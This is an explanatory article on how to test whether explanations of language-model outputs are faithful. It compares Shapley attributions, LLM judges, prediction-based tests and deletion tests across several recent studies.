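Explanations from Qwen2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's outputs on altered exam questions with 80.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for GPT-4o's own explanations. On short film-review sentences, the accuracies were closer, at 89.6% and 91.7%.

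In a more practical test, Liu and colleagues shortened prompts by deleting the least important worked examples while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 55% of the examples using explanations from cheaper models, 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations, and 46% by deleting at random. The cheaper models therefore provided about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own explanations provided. Liu and colleagues report the result as 91.3% of the full method's performance, a measure on which random deletion would score about 75%.

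Checking that both models give the same answer can miss an important difference in how they reach it. A large model may have learned the standard dose in training, while a small one has to get it from note A or B. Both answer correctly when the prompt contains all three notes, so the case passes the check. The small model's explanation would then credit A and B for a fact that the large model could supply without them.

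## Can an LLM judge tell a good explanation from a bad one?

Many explanations are sentences rather than lists of scores, so researchers can't compare them directly with Shapley values. Instead, they often ask an LLM judge how good the explanation is. For example, the judge might receive the doctor's question, the three notes, the answer and the explanation "The model took the standard dose from note A and halved it because of note C". It then grades that explanation, without dividing credit among the notes or scoring the model's answer.

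### One grading prompt, criterion by criterion

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) used such a judge to compare ten ways of explaining what small language models do. The paper's own method, DST, reads the model's internal state at each layer just before it answers, lists the words that this state favours, and links them to the parts of the prompt that support them. Some of the test questions contain an ambiguous word and a clue to its meaning. In one, the speaker is in a forest, sees a trunk and asks whether it is an automobile part. The model wrongly answers "Yes".

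Bhatia and colleagues turned each method's output into a short explanation, and the judge scored the explanation's faithfulness from 0 to 10. The grading prompt defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies the evidence the model "likely used" and describes a mechanism that plausibly accounts for its output. The prompt divides the points among three criteria.

| Criterion | Points | What the judge can check by reading | What it can't check |
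|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence grounding | 4 | Whether the cited words are in the prompt and bear on the question | Whether those words drove the answer |
| Mechanistic plausibility | 4 | Whether the account is coherent and would lead to this answer | Whether anything like it happened inside the model |
| Specificity and non-contradiction | 2 | Whether the account concerns this case and fits the prompt and answer | Whether the answer is right, if the judge doesn't know |

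At most 2 of the 10 points therefore depend only on things the judge can know. According to the paper, the judge also sees the correct answer, but the printed prompt has no place for it. Seeing it would help the judge with the third criterion, but the correct answer reveals very little about how a model reached a wrong one.

The judge's prompt defines faithfulness as matching the model's behaviour, not being persuasive. But the only behaviour the judge sees is the answer, and many different explanations fit the same answer. The sentence about notes A and C would probably get a nearly perfect score even if the model had taken the dose from note B or remembered it from training.

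One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. The prompt says that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra, then asks whether Chad's capital is named Canberra. The model answers "No". An explanation that appealed to real-world geography scored 2.15 from the LLM judges and 3.30 from people, because it disregarded the prompt. But the model's answer also disregarded the prompt, and real-world geography may have driven that answer. If so, the graders marked down a faithful explanation because it described bad reasoning.

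The rubric also penalises lists of influential words because they describe no mechanism. Even a perfectly accurate list might earn only about 6 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, attention averaged 0.23, LIME 0.25 and DST 0.71. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since Bhatia and colleagues note that attribution methods often highlight the ambiguous word and miss the clue. We can't tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from that failure and how much from the penalty for giving a list.

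To check their scoring, Bhatia and colleagues had five LLMs grade 100 explanations. The five agreed closely (kappa = 0.85), and their average grades correlated at 0.92 with the paper's scores. A small, informal group of people gave similar marks. These checks all compare one reader's opinion with another's, so they can't show whether a high-scoring explanation is right about the model.

### When a true reason isn't enough

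A better test of a judge needs cases where the correct verdict can be established without relying on a reader. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, found such cases in systems that approve or deny requests by fixed rules, with an LLM writing the explanation. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has net assets above $100,000 and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars it from admission. Gemma-4-12B explains that the family's assets are too high. This is true, but if the family reduces them below the limit and reapplies, the home will still disqualify it.

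Arunkumar V's test asks whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could reverse the decision:

1. An LLM lists the facts that the explanation gives as reasons.
2. A program keeps all other facts fixed, along with whatever the person is asking for, and checks whether any new values for the listed facts would satisfy the rules.
3. If some combination of values works, the explanation passes.

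The second step is exact because the rules are a program with a limited number of possible inputs. The first step could introduce errors, but when the author listed the facts by hand for 200 explanations, the final verdict stayed the same for 95% of them.

Twenty LLMs explained denials from seven rule systems, four for software access and three for US benefits. Three judges then each rated 2,800 of these explanations, 20 for each combination of LLM and rule system. All the cases had several reasons for denial. The judges saw the rules, the case and the explanation, and answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

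- Are the reasons true of this case?
- If the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons, and nothing else, would the rules then allow the request?
- How good is the explanation overall?

In the table, AUROC shows how well each rating separates explanations that pass the exact test from those that fail, with 0.5 for chance.

| Judge | Share rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, true reasons | AUROC, outcome of the change | AUROC, overall quality |
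|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The question about true reasons barely separates good explanations from bad ones, and a more accurate judge wouldn't fix this. Arunkumar V had a program check whether each explanation named a reason that the rules had applied, and this exact check had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance. When a person is rejected for two independent reasons, an explanation that names either one is correct, but fixing only that one still leaves the person rejected. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete reason, 37% would have left the person rejected even if they had followed the explanation.

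The question about the outcome works much better because the judge has the rules and can apply them to the changed case, but it still needs a capable judge. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, while counting the facts in an explanation gave 0.75 on a larger set from the same experiment. The exact test was needed to find out which judge to trust.

The judge also rated quality more accurately when it answered the outcome question first. When GPT-6 Luna rated 700 explanations again with one question per call, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUROC for the outcome question stayed at about 0.97. Working out the consequences of a change seems to help the judge assess an explanation's quality immediately afterwards.

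The exact test is a fairly low bar because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites works, even if it recommends a different change. Arunkumar V had three smaller models tell people exactly what to change. Following the advice literally worked for only 59% to 64% of the explanations that passed.

Notes A and B raise the same problem as the family's assets and home. "The model got the standard dose from note A" may be true, but removing note A wouldn't change the answer. The housing judge could read the rules, but nobody has a set of rules for how an LLM turns notes into a dose, so a judge would have to guess what would happen without note A. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that strong models can guess quite well, but an engineer can find out by deleting the note and running the model.

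### Agreement with an expert

When no exact test exists, researchers often check the LLM judge against an expert. In the legal study by Namazov and colleagues, an expert reviewed sets of passages selected by an automatic method or another expert. For each set, the reviewer judged whether the passages supported the court's finding of a human rights violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it. Three open models answered the same questions.

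Kappa ranged from −0.23 (below chance) for Gemma 2 on support to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency. Most of the intervals included zero. Showing the judges four of the expert's verdicts as examples had mixed effects. On sufficiency, Gemma's kappa rose from −0.03 to 0.20, while Llama's fell from 0.40 to 0.30.

The judges sometimes agreed with each other far more than with the expert. When the examples included a polished version of the expert's comments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. Close agreement among LLMs, such as the 0.85 for Bhatia and colleagues' panel, is therefore weak evidence that they are right. These judges are old and the sample is tiny, so we can't infer much from their low scores about how well a current model would do.

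Even a judge that always matched the expert would only be measuring plausibility. One of the automatic methods, MaRC, chose passages that did well on removal tests. The classifier stayed more confident when given only MaRC's passages than when given only those from other methods, and lost more confidence when MaRC's were removed. But the expert found seven of MaRC's ten sets neither supportive nor sufficient. The automatic methods often selected broken fragments such as "stated that, based". A fragment that means nothing to a lawyer can still influence a classifier, so both results may be correct.

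### Judges whose reasons follow the label

LLM judges usually give reasons for their marks, but those reasons can help check the marks only if they depend on the text being judged. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether they do. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to an older kind of program.

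In one test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then saw the original labels and changed their verdict in about 75% to 85% of cases. The explanations changed a great deal even when the verdict was the same as without labels, by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to Tapwal and colleagues. This range is hard to interpret, because two unrelated explanations would score only about 0.5 by their formula. It may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a threshold, which they also define.

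Giving the judge a list of criteria made it favor padded summaries more. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, its chance of winning rose by 4 to 11 percentage points under a plain prompt, and by 9 to 14 points under a prompt that told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. The judge may mistake padding for completeness when it looks for something to write about each criterion.

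A stricter procedure worked better. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, with quotations, and can't edit them later. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and chooses a winner. Under this procedure, padding raised a summary's chance of winning by at most 2 points, and revealing the labels changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. Some of this stability comes from the judge declaring more ties, which is right for paraphrases but doesn't help choose between explanations that differ. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and gave no confidence intervals.

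Anyone grading explanations should at least hide which method produced each one. That may not be enough, because an explanation from DST can cite a network of concepts and the layer where the model went wrong, which sounds expert whether or not it is accurate. Locked notes would make the judge quote its evidence, but the evidence would still come from the prompt, the answer and the explanation.

### Asking for a prediction instead of a grade

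A more objective approach is to test whether the explanation helps the judge predict what the model will do next:

1. Show the judge a question and the model's answer, and have it predict the model's answer to a changed question.
2. Repeat this with the explanation included.
3. Run the model on the changed question and score both predictions.

The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy from step 1 to step 2. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability.

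Suppose the changed prompt leaves out note C. If the explanation is that the model halved the dose because of note C, the judge should predict the full dose, but if it is that the patient is old, the judge should predict half the dose again. The engineer then runs the model and scores each prediction against what it actually writes, so nobody has to decide which explanation sounds better. A persuasive but false explanation should lead to wrong predictions. Scoring against the model's output also avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't label explanations as faithful.

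In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this test to compare attributions with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5 mini predicted a model's answer to the second question from its answer to the first. MExGen produced the attributions, and a template put them into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the lowest and highest gains among the three models, in percentage points of exactly correct predictions.

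| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, reworded by an LLM | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

MExGen seems to find useful sentences. For Llama-3-8B, the top sentence it picked raised the judge's accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. Giving the judge the top word as well reduced the gain, even though the judge then had strictly more information. Rewording the evidence removed most of the gain. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead of GPT-5 mini, the gain from the top sentence for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from Llama's written reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9.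 The scores for attributions therefore depend heavily on the judge and the wording.

The printed prompts also don't give the judge the passage. A quoted sentence may therefore help because it contains the answer to the second question, even if it reveals nothing about the model. In Hong and Roth's most informative test, the judge used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage or the task. The remaining 6 points are a better estimate of what the reasoning reveals about Llama itself.

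### Stronger judges and human readers

The same researchers' earlier paper, Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, shows that the gain depends on which judge makes the prediction. It uses yes-or-no questions and changes them in several ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or reversing an assumption. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points on average, but a stronger judge's by only 15 to 16. The stronger judge was already more accurate without explanations. For example, when the changed question included extra facts, it was right 62.7% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

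Accuracy of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is worse than a coin toss. The likely reason is that the judges could decline to guess, since the paper separately reports how often they guessed. Explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by making judges more willing to answer, rather than by informing them better.

Explanations improved human readers' predictions far less than the LLM judge's. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to 700 changed questions, and explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Sometimes a reader predicted correctly without the explanation, then switched to the wrong prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail in it. The LLM judge matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so its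 large gains don't show that explanations help people.

These results and the similar findings of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are fairly encouraging for LLM predictors, but they weaken the hope that a reader will notice a bad explanation.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

A gain in the judge's accuracy shows that an explanation contains useful information, but that information need not describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a pharmacist who had never seen the model could explain clearly why a patient needs half the dose. That explanation would help a judge predict the answers of any competent model, even one that used a completely different method. Comparing the gain with the gain from another author's explanation, as Hong and Roth did with other models' reasoning, helps separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the model.

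The choice of changed questions matters too. If every question is close to the original, the judge can repeat the first answer without using the explanation. If a question changes something the explanation doesn't mention, even a faithful explanation won't help. For attributions, the natural change is to remove parts that were scored, because the explanation covers each of them.

Even then, a good attribution can produce bad predictions. The exact Shapley values of the three notes are 3, 3 and 4, and a judge that saw only those numbers might predict that removing note A would lower the score by 3, when the answer would still score 10. The explanation "The model needs note C and either A or B" would give the right prediction for every combination that earns full marks, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit.

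## Does agreement with Shapley values show that an explanation is faithful?

With three agents, SLIC's credit scores had an average tau-b of 0.81 with exact Shapley values. It is tempting to conclude that SLIC explains the agents' contributions faithfully, but that takes several assumptions. Applied to the parts of a prompt, the argument runs like this:

1. The value function measures the behaviour that someone wants to explain.
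2. The reference attribution is close to the exact Shapley values of that function.
3. The method agrees with the reference because both are right, and not because both make the same mistakes.
4. Removing parts is a fair way to find out how the model uses them.
5. So a method that agrees with the reference describes how the model uses the parts.

The argument fails if even one of its premises is false. Inferring unfaithfulness from disagreement is even weaker. Leave-one-out's scores of 0, 0 and 6 differ greatly from the Shapley values of 3, 3 and 4, but they correctly report how much each single deletion lowers the value being explained.

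### Explaining the right behaviour

A method can match the reference perfectly and still explain the wrong thing, as when the value function measures similarity of wording but the doctor cares about the dose. The mistake is usually harder to see than in this example. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP inside GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, as it processed sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these features whether the review is positive, and used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features.

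To test whether the features mattered to GPT-2 itself, each one was raised separately, and the shift in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word was measured. The results are for 116 features and a probe with one hidden layer.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP with each of two gradient methods | 0.42 and 0.62 |
| The two gradient methods with each other | 0.80 |
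| SHAP with the size of the effect on GPT-2 | 0.28 |
| SHAP with the direction of the effect on GPT-2 | −0.16 (not significant) |

The methods agreed with each other much more than they agreed with GPT-2. With a second probe, which was linear, all three gave identical scores because their formulas become the same. Their agreement was therefore no more evidence of faithfulness than one method alone would have been.

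Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among methods can't replace a causal test, which seems right. Their results are weaker evidence about SHAP, because its scores explain the probe while the causal test measures GPT-2. A feature can help the probe identify positive reviews even if it doesn't affect GPT-2's next-word prediction. They chose this setup deliberately, but it means SHAP could have described the probe perfectly and still done badly on the causal test.

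The poor result for direction probably also comes from averaging the SHAP scores. With the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in a background sample of 100 sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. A sentence-by-sentence comparison, limited to active features, gave a correlation of 0.14 between SHAP scores and the direction of the effect, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

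### Accurate references and shared mistakes

Random errors in the reference Shapley values usually lower agreement, even for a perfect explanation method. High agreement is therefore some evidence that the reference values aren't too noisy, unless the method has the same errors.

If the same LLM judges the outputs used to compute Shapley values and also writes the explanation, the two attributions may well share its errors. Suppose the LLM misreads agent A's text as recommending a harmful drug, which lowers A's Shapley value. When asked to trace the source of the penalty, the same LLM blames A. The two attributions agree, although A did nothing wrong.

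In Jiang and colleagues' main experiment, SLIC and the holistic judge both used the LLM that did the scoring for the reference, so using the same model can't by itself explain why SLIC did better. But SLIC goes through the rubric one criterion at a time, as the scoring does, so it may repeat more of the scorer's misreadings. Jiang and colleagues also tested SLIC with other LLMs, but without exact Shapley values for comparison.

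A researcher could check this by recalculating the reference with a judge from another developer, or with human marks for a sample of cases. If SLIC agrees well with the reference from its own model but much less with equally reliable references from other sources, part of the original agreement came from shared mistakes.

### Deletion tests

Instead of comparing an attribution with Shapley values, a researcher can test whether the parts it ranks highest make a difference. Most studies use some version of this procedure:

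1. Rank the parts by their scores.
2. Remove the highest-ranked parts, run the model again and measure how far the value falls. This is comprehensiveness, and a large fall is good.
3. Go back to the full prompt, keep only those parts and measure how much of the value survives. This is sufficiency.
4. Repeat both measurements with the same number of randomly chosen parts.

The random comparison matters because removing almost anything from a prompt can change a model's output. If the prompt says there are three notes but contains only two, the model may output a request for the missing note instead of a dose, whichever note was removed.

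These tests use the order of the scores and ignore their sizes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a measure called infidelity, which does depend on size. Infidelity is the average squared error when the effect of a change is predicted from the scores of the affected parts. The table shows all three measures for the dosing example. The first two remove or keep one note at a time, and infidelity uses all seven possible removals.

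| Measure | Shapley (3, 3, 4) | Leave-one-out (0, 0, 6) | Holistic judge (5, 1, 4) | Random note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks lost without the top note | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Marks left with only the top note | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 5.7 | 16.6 | 8.0 | – |

Removing note C does more damage than removing any other single note, but C is the least useful note on its own, so a ranking that puts it first does best on one test of order and worse than chance on the other. Leave-one-out ties with the Shapley values on both tests, but its infidelity is almost three times theirs because it predicts that removing notes A and B together would have no effect.

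### The teaching-quality study

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) uses a deletion test to compare SHAP with sentences chosen by LLMs. The data come from more than 1,600 transcripts of primary-school maths lessons, divided into 6,005 segments of 15 minutes. One expert had rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to students.

They fine-tuned eight small language models, such as BERT, on 4,775 segments to predict the rating, and used SHAP to score each sentence's contribution to the prediction. They also prompted nine open LLMs to rate the segments and list the ten most influential sentences. On the remaining 1,230 segments, they removed each model's top ten sentences one by one and had the same model rate the transcript again. For six of the models, they also removed random sentences of similar length. The table shows the average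 fall in the rating after all ten removals. A minus sign means the rating rose.

| Model | How the sentences were chosen | Top ten removed | Random ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.329 | 0.082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.219 | 0.075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.049 | −0.064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The LLM's own list | 0.388 | −0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The LLM's own list | 0.174 | −0.076 |
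| Mistral Small | The LLM's own list | 0.033 | 0.016 |

Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but the totals don't clearly support this. The largest fall came from an LLM's own list, and the averages over all models are nearly the same, at 0.18 points for SHAP and 0.17 for the LLMs. These averages also keep the sign of each change, so a fall of one point in one segment cancels a rise of one point in another.

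The order of the sentences is better evidence for SHAP. Removing BERT large's top sentence lowered the rating by 0.080, and removing each later sentence lowered it less, as should happen with a good ranking. Removing the LLMs' top sentences made almost no difference on average. The sentence that Qwen3 235B ranked last of ten accounted for 0.141 of the total fall of 0.388.

The bigger difficulty is that SHAP explained the fine-tuned models while the lists explained the prompted LLMs. A larger fall in rating could therefore mean either a better explanation or a model that reacts more strongly to missing sentences. The models' ratings also vary by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for DeBERTa V3 large and 1.60 for Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing each model's total fall by its standard deviation gives 0.24 to 1.08 for SHAP and 0.04 to 0.34 for the LLMs, which favours SHAP much more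 than the raw totals do. To separate the method from the model, the researchers would have to use SHAP and an LLM's own list to explain the same LLM.

The cross-model test partly addresses this. When Bueno and colleagues removed the LLMs' chosen sentences from the fine-tuned models' transcripts, the ratings changed much less than when they removed SHAP's sentences. When they removed SHAP's sentences from the LLMs' transcripts, the first removal often changed the LLM's rating a lot, and later removals added little. This is decent evidence for SHAP, because removing sentences chosen to explain BERT changed some LLMs' ratings more than removing the LLMs' own first choices did.

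But the LLMs may have listed the sentences an expert ought to notice, rather than those that influenced the model's prediction. The prompt asked which sentences most influenced the rating, but described it as an expert's rating when a model had predicted it. The published examples fit this explanation. Only the LLMs chose "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side", which is recognisably feedback, while SHAP's choices include "635." The LLMs' lists and SHAP's shared only one or two sentences in ten.

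The fine-tuned models also predicted the expert's ratings no better than guessing the same number every time, with an average error of about one point. SHAP can explain such a model faithfully, but a teacher shouldn't treat the explanation as advice about teaching.

### Keeping the amount of text equal

A deletion test is unfair if it lets some methods keep more of the text than others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies this problem in a test that treats each score as a probability. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the prompt and is otherwise blanked out. The test then measures how much the model's predictions change. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, so the predictions change little and the method does well even if its scores are meaningless.

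They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the tokens on average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half the tokens on average, but squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps 36%. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. Its two result columns are on different scales, so only the ranks are comparable. The controlled test also includes one more method.

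| Method | Words kept originally | Original result (rank of 8) | Controlled result (rank of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM, their own method | 62 | 0.138 (1st) | 0.590 (3rd) |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 (2nd) | 0.551 (9th) |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 (7th) | 0.603 (1st) |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 (8th) | 0.592 (2nd) |

Random scores fell from second place to last, and the two lowest-ranked methods rose to the top. Huang and Chan did not include a Shapley method, but the original test would have put one at a severe disadvantage. If Shapley values are non-negative and add up to 1, the test keeps only one part of the prompt on average, however long the prompt is.

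Even with equal amounts of text, the test isn't fully reliable. In the version that removes high-scoring tokens, random scores beat seven of the eight real methods on short film-review sentences. Either those methods found the wrong words, or blanking out tokens disturbs the model so much that the choice of words hardly matters.

Shilpika and colleagues avoid blanks altogether. Their score for a token is

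A = log [ P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The second probability comes from trying every token in the model's vocabulary in that position and weighting each result by how well the token fits the rest of the prompt. The score therefore depends mostly on plausible text. But it shares leave-one-out's weakness. If notes A and B both give the dose as 10 mg, the model can infer a missing "10" in one note from the other, so both "10"s score near zero.

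They compared this score with LIME, leave-one-out, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two other methods on infidelity and three deletion tests. They report that it usually did better than the others or came close. This is weak evidence because they used only seven prompts and six small models. They also "deleted" tokens by replacing them instead of removing them, which may have favored a method based on replacement.

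One example is more persuasive than the averages. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling answer to a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The scores suggested that the word "Passage", which introduced the text, was making that answer less likely and that "Sentence" would suit the model better. With "Sentence" in its place, the model gave a more coherent answer.

### Tests with a known cause

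Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* by planting the information a model needed in its prompt. They hid a sentence giving the password to "the zone of Hagazin" in a long, irrelevant text, asked Llama-2-7B for the password, and checked that it answered correctly. A good attribution should give nearly all the credit to the hidden sentence, the question and the system prompt.

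All seven methods, including TokenSHAP, gave more than half of the credit to irrelevant text even in the shortest prompts. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several did little better than giving every token the same score. However, tiny errors add up in a long prompt. If 50 relevant tokens score 1 each and 4,000 irrelevant ones score 0.02 each, the relevant tokens get only 38% of the credit but still have the 50 highest scores. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the methods divide credit badly than that they fail to find the cause. They are also weak evidence about exact Shapley values, since TokenSHAP's scores may not be Shapley values.

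In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build pairs of complete texts with a known difference between them. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants:

1. The researchers write rules for how some facts about an applicant influence others. Gender, for example, affects the applicant's quality rating only through facts such as education and work experience.
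2. A program draws a set of facts from these rules, and GPT-4o turns them into a personal statement, using a given template and background story.
3. The program changes one fact, such as gender, and recalculates the facts that depend on it, keeping all the random numbers the same.
4. GPT-4o writes the statement again at temperature 0, with the same template and story.
5. The model under study rates both statements. The difference is the reference effect of changing that fact.

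The model is always given complete texts. One of the measures, order-faithfulness, is how often an explanation correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on a prediction. Guessing would score about 0.5. The best method, which estimates the effect of changing a fact by finding a similar existing text in which that fact is different, scored 0.74. Asking an LLM to rewrite the text scored only 0.49. LLM rewriting had beaten this kind of matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, where people had written the altered texts. The choice of reference reversed the ranking, and it could do the same in a comparison with Shapley values.

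Toker and colleagues tested one Shapley-based method, ConceptShap, but only on identifying which facts matter most across a whole dataset. In each of the two examples they print, ConceptShap found one of the three most important facts, while the best matching method found two in one example and all three in the other.

LIBERTy is a limited model for testing prompt attributions because its reference depends on GPT-4o changing only what it should. The reference also measures the full effect of a fact, including everything that follows from it, without dividing credit among passages. But its method of changing a text instead of cutting it is easy to apply to prompts. A researcher could replace note C with a note saying that the patient needs the standard dose, and every version of the prompt would be one a doctor might send.

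### Do deletion tests favour deletion-based methods?

Shapley values are computed by scoring reduced prompts, and a deletion test also scores reduced prompts, so critics can fairly object that the test favors methods that already use such scores. The problem is clearest for leave-one-out. When a test removes one part and uses the same scores, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it ranks the parts by exactly the drop in score that the test measures. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's internal representation at a time. They say it should in theory set the upper limit on deletion tests that measure changes in probability. Their own deletion test counted changed answers instead, and attention beat Value Zeroing on one of the two models.

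Shapley values have a smaller advantage because they average over many subsets that a given test never uses. In the dosing example, keeping only the note with the highest Shapley value did worse than keeping one chosen at random. Still, a method that scores every subset has an advantage over one that uses only the prompt.

The best reply is that this head start is fair when the question is what happens if parts are removed. An engineer deciding which documents to delete should prefer a method that has measured the effect of deleting them over a judge that only reads the prompt and has to predict it. The researcher can also make the test harder by using newly written answers, combinations of parts that the method has not scored, and a different judge. A method that has only fitted the noise in its own scores will then do worse.

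I find this convincing for claims about removal, but it doesn't support the larger claim that Shapley values show how the model used the prompt. Testing that claim requires experiments that delete nothing, such as replacing a note, planting a known cause or predicting the model's next answer. The studies described here that used planted causes or rewritten texts did not calculate exact Shapley values for passages in a prompt, although doing so is practical for a few documents.
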